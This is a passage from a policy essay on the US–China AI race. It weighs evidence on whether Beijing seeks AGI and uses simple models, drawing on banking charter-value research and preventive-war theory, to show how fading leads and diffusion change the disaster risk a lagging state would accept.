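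These companies also have commercial reasons to warn about China. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Restricting those chips would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Lobbyists can also invoke a race with China without believing that the winner takes everything. Arbel and Tokson describe industry lobbyists who cited the race to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

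### Doubts about a single finish line

Many American specialists reject the idea of one race with one winner. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre describe five contests. In four of them, countries compete to invent advanced AI, use it in their armed forces, spread it through their economies and supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say the United States and China should both avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in invention, but that being first may not be decisive as powerful models become easier to get.

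Their list also makes it harder to say who is behind. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, and Kahl and Mitre think the close ties between its industry and military help it turn commercial technology into weapons. A Chinese leader who cares most about factories might not think China is behind.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, doubts that the first country to reach advanced AI would benefit immediately. The gains would arrive over years, and accidents and misuse would reduce them. A country that adopted AI later but had fewer accidents could end up better off. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line. In their view, the only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They argue that politicians who talk of winning should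 admit this.

Unlike some other critics of the race metaphor, Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them leads the world. Späth argues that most countries, by contrast, can get all the AI they need without building the most advanced models themselves. Even so, losing a contest for world leadership is much less severe than being subjugated.

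### Two readings of China's plans

Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI has grown from a distant research aim into an explicit policy goal. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argues that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They draw opposite conclusions from many of the same documents:

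| Document or event | Jamestown Foundation | Chan |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Sets generalizable intelligence as a core research target | Mentions AGI once, in passing |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | First systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable | Hardly different from policies on ordinary AI |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Tacitly endorses AGI as attainable | Xi stresses AI's strategic importance without mentioning AGI |
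| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Ties AGI to national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Concerns applications and adoption, with no direct reference to AGI |

Part of the dispute is over the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to AI for a single task. China's top leaders used the term at a Politburo meeting in 2023, and Chan cites a later *People's Daily* article as evidence that they meant general-purpose AI. But the article also calls this kind of AI "strong AI" and describes it as generalizing the way people do, which is close to the American meaning of AGI.

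Translation can also make Chinese ambitions sound more absolute. The Jamestown Foundation translated Xi Jinping as urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese phrase has no word for "decisive" and means roughly to get in early and gain an advantage, which politicians say about many industries.

The AI Plus plan from China's cabinet, the State Council, is easier to interpret because it contains numbers. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. These targets measure how widely people and businesses use AI, so China could meet them all with models somewhat behind the best American ones.

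Xi's recent speeches have a similar emphasis. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he told business leaders in Shenzhen that China was a huge testing ground for robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones. A day later, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he urged the region's governments to encourage "the broad application of AI". The speeches are weak evidence of what he believes, because a host courting foreign investors and trading partners would be unlikely to announce a plan to dominate them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meetings Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. But a country that was behind in AI and wanted the country ahead to slow down would also have reason to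 call for controls.

### Wanting AGI without expecting the winner to take everything

Chinese company heads talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's destination. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go beyond AGI to a superintelligence that can improve itself. But company statements may reveal little about the government's views. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* cautions that Chinese executives often give personal opinions and that their companies may have no agreed definition of AGI.

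A company or government can also want AGI without thinking that coming second would be catastrophic. Chan finds that Chinese discussions of AGI mostly lack the winner-take-all idea. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Beijing that once someone has shown a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Anyone who believes this will expect losing the race only to delay them, and has good reason to let the leader take the risks of going first.

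The evidence for the opposite reading is mostly about what Beijing wants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that China's national government shares the goal of building AGI and is racing the United States to do so. The Jamestown Foundation describes state-backed AGI institutes, local competitions and subsidies, and a drive for "self-reliant" technology. A government that fears depending on foreign AI will want its own AGI, but it does not need to build it first. The Jamestown Foundation also finds that Beijing regards spreading AI through the economy and advancing the frontier as mutually reinforcing, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to.

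None of this evidence supports the Lowy Institute article's claim that American and Chinese leaders both consider defeat worse than a high risk of ruin. Some American officials have come close to expressing that view. Nothing comparable appears in the Chinese documents and speeches, though Chinese leaders might hold the view in private.

### What the two governments do

Chan suggests watching what Beijing does. If it were sprinting towards AGI, it would import as many advanced American chips as possible, bring the country's computing power under central control and stop its companies from giving their best models away. As of February 2026, it was instead restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Chinese chipmakers, leaving the big data centres to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and promoting open models.

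The chip decision is the strongest evidence, because it slowed Chinese AI companies when they were short of computing power. A government that expected the first AGI to arrive within two years and decide the race would be unlikely to have accepted that delay. It might have done so if it expected AGI in fifteen years, since by then it would need chips that the United States could not cut off. The decision therefore counts against a belief that a decisive prize is near, and less strongly against a belief that there is one. Chan notes that Chinese policymakers are unsure whether current methods can lead to AGI. If they came to expect it within a few years, they might also see more danger in losing.

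China's open models are weaker evidence that its leaders don't see AI as a decisive weapon. Giving away such a weapon would make no sense, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes open release as a way for Chinese companies to win users around the world and then sell them services. A laggard also has less reason to keep its models closed, because it has fewer secrets to protect.

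Spending is hard to interpret as evidence of what leaders believe. Brookings puts the AI spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026, but these companies expect to profit from AI whether or not it settles the contest between the United States and China. Chinese companies have less money and cannot freely buy the best chips, so lower spending would reflect their means as well as their government's beliefs.

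The American government has not consistently acted on the winner-take-all belief either. It relaxed its controls on selling H200 chips to China, although Anthropic had told the Senate that chips were what could let China catch up. A government that believed the first AGI would decide everything would probably not sell its rival the chips to build it. One that measured victory by market share, as Sacks did, might want Chinese companies to depend on American chips. Beijing also limited how many H200s China took, so both governments chose trade and industry over speed in this case.

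Chan doubts that China has a secret AGI project, partly because Chinese cities and universities run AGI institutes openly and Beijing lets companies discuss AGI freely. This openness does not rule one out, but a secret project large enough to compete with the leading American companies would need enormous numbers of chips, which would be difficult to hide.

### How one side's belief can reach the other

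Even if Chinese leaders do not now believe that losing the race would mean total defeat, American leaders could persuade them that it would. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it can push others to compete and crowd out discussion of how to develop AI safely. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country invests to protect itself, the other sees the investment as a threat, and both then have real evidence of a race.

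A promise of "dominance" is especially likely to have this effect, because it shows the laggard how the leader would use a victory. Anthropic's 2026 paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028 does the same. It also uses the word "dominance" and urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. Chinese officials can read the paper, even though its audience is American.

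Chan reports that officials in the Biden administration feared China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first, and that this fear became a key reason for the export controls on advanced chips. Chinese leaders could infer from the controls that Washington considers AI decisive, and that the United States would cut them off from more if its lead grew. The controls may persuade them more effectively than speeches, because the United States loses sales by imposing them.

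In the example at the start of this section, hurrying would become the laggard's better choice if talk and controls raised its e only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3. But controls can also take away the means to gamble. Suppose a chip shortage meant that hurrying could raise the laggard's chance of finishing first only from 10 to 12 percent. If it hurried, it would win safely just 9.6 percent of the time, and it would do better to stay careful even with an e of 0.9. Controls are most dangerous when they hurt the laggard without stopping it from catching up, because they give it a reason to gamble while leaving it able to do so.

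So far, Beijing seems to have concluded from the controls that it cannot rely on American suppliers. It has supported its own chipmakers, while Chinese companies have learned to build strong models with less computing power. A country preparing for a long contest would do the same, even if it did not believe that the loser gets nothing. Relations have suffered in other ways. The Wire China points out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put a leading Beijing AI laboratory on a trade blacklist. Both steps make it harder for each side to learn what the other thinks.

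The dialogue the two governments agreed to in September 2026 and their planned channel for AI incidents could both help. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. An emergency channel would also do little to change a settled belief about what defeat would mean.

Chinese advances in AI can also alarm Americans. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a Chinese commentary that calls for cooperation, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model intensified the debate in Washington about China's progress. The US vice president has already compared defeat to enslavement, and the defense secretary has argued for accepting the risks of imperfect AI. America can hold these views and still have good reason to be careful while it leads, but the same views would give it a reason to gamble if a Chinese company took a clear lead.

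## How the incentive changes when the gains from AI spread gradually

A government that expects the loser to catch up within a few years has less to fear from losing than one that expects the winner to take everything, so it should be more careful. But a race can still offer prizes worth gambling for even if AI spreads gradually, and a state that expects a slow decline may want to act while it still can.

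### What a fading lead is worth

Suppose winning gives a state an advantage over its rival worth a in the first year. The advantage then fades at a rate k as the rival catches up, and governments discount future benefits at a rate r. Fading and discounting both shrink the later years, so the two rates add. Over all future years, the lead is worth

a/(r + k)

This is also the loss from defeat, e, because it is what the loser misses, measured on a scale where a shared disaster is a loss of 1. With r = 0.03 and a = 0.024, a permanent lead gives e = 0.024/0.03 = 0.8. If the lead fades at k = 0.2, it halves in three and a half years, and e is 0.024/0.23, or about 0.10.

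The last row of the table shows the earlier limit on disaster risk, Δp × e/(1 − e), for a gamble that raises the laggard's chance of winning by ten percentage points.

| Fading rate (k) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the lead to halve | Never | 35 years | 14 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| Cost of defeat (e) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Highest acceptable disaster risk | 40% | 9.2% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

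Most of the drop in acceptable risk occurs while fading is still slow. A lead that takes 35 years to halve would outlast most political careers, yet the laggard accepts less than a quarter of the risk it would accept to avoid permanent defeat. At a discount rate of 3 percent, half the value of a permanent lead comes from the years after the 23rd, and even slow fading removes much of that. To illustrate how gaps close, Sytsma uses a rate of 0.14, which halves a gap in about five years. Using that rate for e, the acceptable risk would be 1.6 percent.

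These risks are still large if the disaster is human extinction. A limit of 1.2 percent is nearly 4,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton reportedly set for the first atomic test.

The result also depends on how patient the government is. An impatient government cares about the next few years, when the winner's advantage is greatest, and gives little weight to the decades of harm that would follow a disaster. If a disaster does the same harm in every future year, a fading lead gives an e of 0.8 × r/(r + k). A government that discounts the future at 20 percent a year, perhaps because its leaders do not expect to stay in office long, then has an e of 0.4 even when the lead halves in three and a half years. It would accept a 6.7 percent risk of disaster for the same ten points.

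Gains can also arrive gradually without reaching the laggard. In Sytsma's model, AI can spread slowly through the leader's economy while the gap between the two countries widens. Suppose the loser's yearly loss started at 0.024 and grew by 1 percent a year until it matched the yearly harm of a disaster, 0.03. The loss from defeat would then be about 0.94, higher than if the lead were permanent but stayed the same size. A slow race therefore lowers e only if the laggard expects to share in the gains.

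### A smaller prize and a smoother payoff

Even if first place becomes less valuable, only one state can come first. Suppose the leader is certain to reach 12 units of progress. The laggard can reach 9 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of reaching 16 or 1. The gamble averages 8.5, so it is bad on average. Whether the laggard takes it depends on how progress turns into rewards:

| Laggard's reward | Safe plan | Gamble | Better choice |
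|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for coming first, otherwise nothing | 0 | 50 | Gamble |
| 10 for coming first, otherwise nothing | 0 | 5 | Gamble |
| 1 for each unit of its own progress | 9 | 8.5 | Safe plan |
| Diminishing returns to its own progress | 9 | 7.5 | Safe plan |
| Diminishing returns, plus 10 for coming first | 9 | 12.5 | Gamble |

With diminishing returns, x units of progress are worth 3√x, so 9 units are worth 9 and 16 units are worth only 12.

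Cutting the prize from 100 to 10 does not change the laggard's choice, because the winner still takes the whole prize and the loser gets none of it. A smaller prize discourages gambling only when the laggard has something else to lose, such as the benefits of its own progress or its safety from a disaster.

When the rewards of a state that is behind rise smoothly with its own progress, it stops wanting risk for its own sake. With diminishing returns, it even turns down fair bets. For example, an even chance of 16 or 2 averages 9 but would be worth only about 8.1 to it.

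Many of the gains from AI could work this way. If a country uses AI to run its hospitals and factories better, most of the benefit does not depend on whether another country did so first. The early uses are also likely to be the most valuable, so returns would diminish. But a bonus for coming first can outweigh these gains. In the example, the laggard gambles if the bonus is above 1 with constant returns, or above 3 with diminishing returns.

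Sharing the prize can also remove the incentive to be first, even if the payoff remains a step. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, with the figures used earlier (a value of 30, a deployment cost of 10 and an 80 percent chance that the system works), the advantage of going first shrinks as the follower's share grows:

| Follower's share | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
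| Advantage of going first | 14 | 9.2 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

At a share of 30 percent, a state would slightly prefer to come second, because only the first state pays the deployment cost. If AGI were worth 100 instead of 30, the follower's share would have to be almost 44 percent for a state to prefer coming second. Diffusion that gives the follower a modest share may therefore calm a race for an ordinary technology but not a race for an enormously valuable one.

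### A future worth protecting

When a race continues after one state has won a round, the loser still has a future to protect, which gives it a reason not to gamble. Economists have studied the same incentive in banks, whose owners want to protect the profits they expect if the bank stays open. The value of those profits is called franchise value or charter value. If a gamble could close the bank, the owners risk losing that value even when they have little of their own money invested.

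*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models how competition weakens this restraint. This example uses its equations with invented figures. A bank holds 100 in insured deposits and none of its owners' money. Prudent loans earn 8 percent. A gamble earns 12 percent with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 20 percent, so it averages 5.6 percent. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank and the deposit insurer pays the depositors. The owners value profit received next year at 90 percent of the same profit received this year.

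| | Bank pays depositors 3% | Bank pays depositors 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from prudent loans | 5 | 1 |
| Expected profit from gambling for a year | 7.2 | 4 |
| Gain this year from gambling | 2.2 | 3 |
| Value today of prudent profits from next year on | 45 | 9 |
| Expected loss of future profits from gambling | 9 | 1.8 |
| Better choice | Prudent loans | Gamble |

In both columns, the owners lose only their future profits if a gamble fails. When competition for deposits pushes the interest rate above 6.4 percent, those profits become too small to be worth protecting. A bank that valued the future as highly as the present would never gamble, because no single year's gain could make up for losing the profits of every later year.

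The same reasoning applies to a laggard. Suppose winning the current round of a race is worth 10 to it, and the rest of its future is worth F whether it wins or loses. F includes ordinary income, independence and the chance to win later rounds. If a disaster would destroy everything, the cost of defeat is

e = 10/(10 + F)

The laggard then accepts 10/F points of disaster risk for each point added to its chance of winning. That is one point if F is 10, but only about a ninth of a point if F is 90. A government that believes the winner takes everything sets F at zero, so it would accept any risk of disaster to improve its chance of winning. F is not a deterrent on top of the limit in the first table, because it is the reason defeat can be so much better than disaster.

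A laggard in a continuing race also has something to lose from a gamble that fails without causing harm, because the failure leaves it further behind at the start of the next round, as in Cabral's endless race.

### What the evidence from banks supports

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used this idea to explain why US deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values, so banks took riskier assets and held less capital. Hellmann and colleagues cite Keeley's finding that reforms increasing competition were associated with lower franchise values and more bank failures. They also note that the United States abolished its ceilings on deposit interest rates before the savings and loan crisis.

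Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) ran a more careful test in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*. American states once kept out banks from other states, then opened their borders to different states at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. When California opened to Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks farther north, so the researchers could compare banks in the same state and year. Using data on 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995, they estimated that moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised two measures of its risk by about 50 percent. Competition also reduced profits and charter values, as the theory predicts.

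The study measured risk from share prices, which respond to good risks as well as bad ones. The result supports the claim that a less valuable future encourages risk-taking, but it does not show that banks took gambles that were bad on average.

By contrast, De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found that among American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, a higher franchise value predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. Government guarantees may partly explain this, because they can make a bank valuable while sheltering it from the consequences of its risks. De Nicolò also found that banks that gained more from guarantees had higher franchise values. The models in the paper still support the basic incentive, but they do not imply that the most valuable banks will be the safest.

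Competition can also lower the interest on loans, which attracts safer borrowers. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which thinner profits bring banks closer to failure, so they choose safer loans, although competition still makes them less stable overall. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results vary systematically with how researchers define competition and stability. The banking evidence therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that a laggard with a good future will be careful.

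In Hellmann and colleagues' model, requiring a bank to hold more of its own capital gives it more to lose today, but also lowers its future profits because capital is expensive. If the owners care enough about the future, the second effect is stronger, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive. Restricting a lagging state's access to chips could similarly encourage it to gamble if the restrictions convince it that it has less of a future to protect.

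### Large prizes within a slow race

Even if most of the gains from AI spread gradually, some may depend on crossing a threshold. One state might achieve a military breakthrough, such as a way to find a rival's submarines. A market might tip towards one country's technology because customers want the system that everyone else uses. For a state just below such a threshold, a little more progress brings a large reward, so the payoff becomes convex again.

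A threshold matters even if the laggard thinks the leader will probably not reach it. Suppose the lead would normally halve every three and a half years, but there is a one-in-four chance that the leader will use it to gain a permanent advantage. The laggard's expected loss from defeat is then 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.28. For a gamble that adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning, the laggard would accept a 3.9 percent risk of disaster, more than three times the 1.2 percent it would accept if it were sure the lead would fade.

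But a state that is past the most important threshold has reason to be cautious. If a nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike protects its independence, more military technology may add little to its security. The state resembles a firm whose assets far exceed its debts. A breakthrough that threatened the arsenal would put the state back near the threshold, where a gamble could be worth taking.

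### Slow decline as a reason to act early

A state can also fear a gradual loss of power. In Fearon's example, a declining state chose war because its chance of winning would fall from 60 to 20 percent within a year.

If the same decline took eight years, at five percentage points a year, the two states could keep the peace. The declining state could still threaten to fight next year, when war would be worth 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5, so its rival would have to offer it at least that much then. Waiting could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than the 5 expected from fighting now. The rival would have to give up at least 95 percent of this year's benefits, but it would also gain from avoiding war. In this example, war becomes unavoidable only if the first year's fall is larger than about 5.6 points.

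If the gains from AI spread gradually, preventive war should be less likely, because states have time to strike a series of bargains. Japan in 1941 faced something closer to a sudden decline, since its planners expected to run out of liquid fuel within a year. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to rivals. They start from the possibility that AGI will radically change the balance of power, and the danger would be smaller if that change took decades.

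A slow decline can still justify large risks if it never ends. Suppose a state's yearly benefits are worth 3, and it discounts the future at 3 percent, so a steady future is worth 100. Winning the race would keep the benefits steady, losing would make them shrink at a rate g each year, and a disaster would leave nothing. The cost of defeat is then g/(0.03 + g):

| Yearly decline after losing (g) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
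|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future after losing | 75 | 60 | 37.5 | 23 |
| Cost of defeat (e) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Highest acceptable disaster risk when Δp = 0.10 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 17% | 33% |

A government that expects to lose 5 percent of what it has each year would thus accept a 17 percent risk of disaster to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, even though no single year would feel like a defeat. If its chance of catching up is shrinking, it also has reason to gamble early. A gamble that adds ten points today might add only two in five years, and the government would then accept only a fifth as much risk.

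If the gains from AI spread, the laggard's income may rise every year even as the leader's rises faster. A government that cares mainly about living standards would then see little reason to gamble, but one that expects the leader to use its greater wealth to take markets, allies or territory might still regard falling behind as a loss.

### Governments that care about rank

Some leaders may want to be first for its own sake, and for them a rival's shrinking lead may be no better than a permanent one. A lead that halves every three and a half years becomes very small, but the halving alone never changes which state is ahead. A trailing state that cares only about rank would therefore feel the same loss even after its rival's material advantage had almost disappeared.

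Most governments that care about rank presumably care about other things as well. Suppose a government counts being second forever as a loss of 0.1 on the disaster scale, on top of the 0.10 from the fading lead. Its e doubles to about 0.20, and the risk it accepts for a ten-point higher chance of winning rises from 1.2 to 2.6 percent. Tojo's fear of third-class status suggests that rank can matter to leaders, though that fear was also about losing power and security.

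Diffusion may also make it less clear which country is ahead, because one can lead in inventing AI, another in using it and a third in selling it abroad. A government that can point to a success in one area may more easily accept second place in another.

### When catching up makes a gamble worthwhile

A state that is hopelessly behind may not gamble because it cannot win. Diffusion can change that by giving it better technology. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, doubling the spread of its results adds only 2.3 percentage points to a laggard's chance of winning when it is 4 units behind, but 13.6 points when it is 2 units behind. Diffusion therefore makes the gamble more effective while making victory less valuable:

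| Laggard's position | Points added to its chance of winning | Cost of defeat (e) | Highest acceptable disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units behind, lead is permanent | 2.3 | 0.80 | 9.1% |
| 2 units behind, lead halves in 35 years | 13.6 | 0.48 | 12.5% |
| 2 units behind, lead halves in 3.5 years | 13.6 | 0.10 | 1.6% |

The laggard becomes more willing to risk a disaster if diffusion helps it catch up but winning still brings a long-lasting lead. This could happen if existing AI models spread quickly but the laggard expects that AGI will not. It would then have the means to compete and would still see a great deal to lose. If it expects any future lead to fade quickly too, the smaller prize outweighs the help in catching up, and the laggard becomes less willing to take the risk.

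As the laggard catches up, it gains less from a wider spread of outcomes and more from extra speed. One more unit of average progress raises the chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points for a state 4 units behind, but by 34 points for a state 1 unit behind. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when states are level. A laggard that has almost caught up may therefore stop looking for an unlikely breakthrough and start skipping safety tests.

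Diffusion can also increase the number of states able to cause a disaster. Kreps and colleagues' collection considers whether AGI will mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If ten states each took an independent 1.2 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11 percent. That is much more than any of them would accept alone, but well below the 40 percent that a single laggard would accept to avoid permanent defeat.
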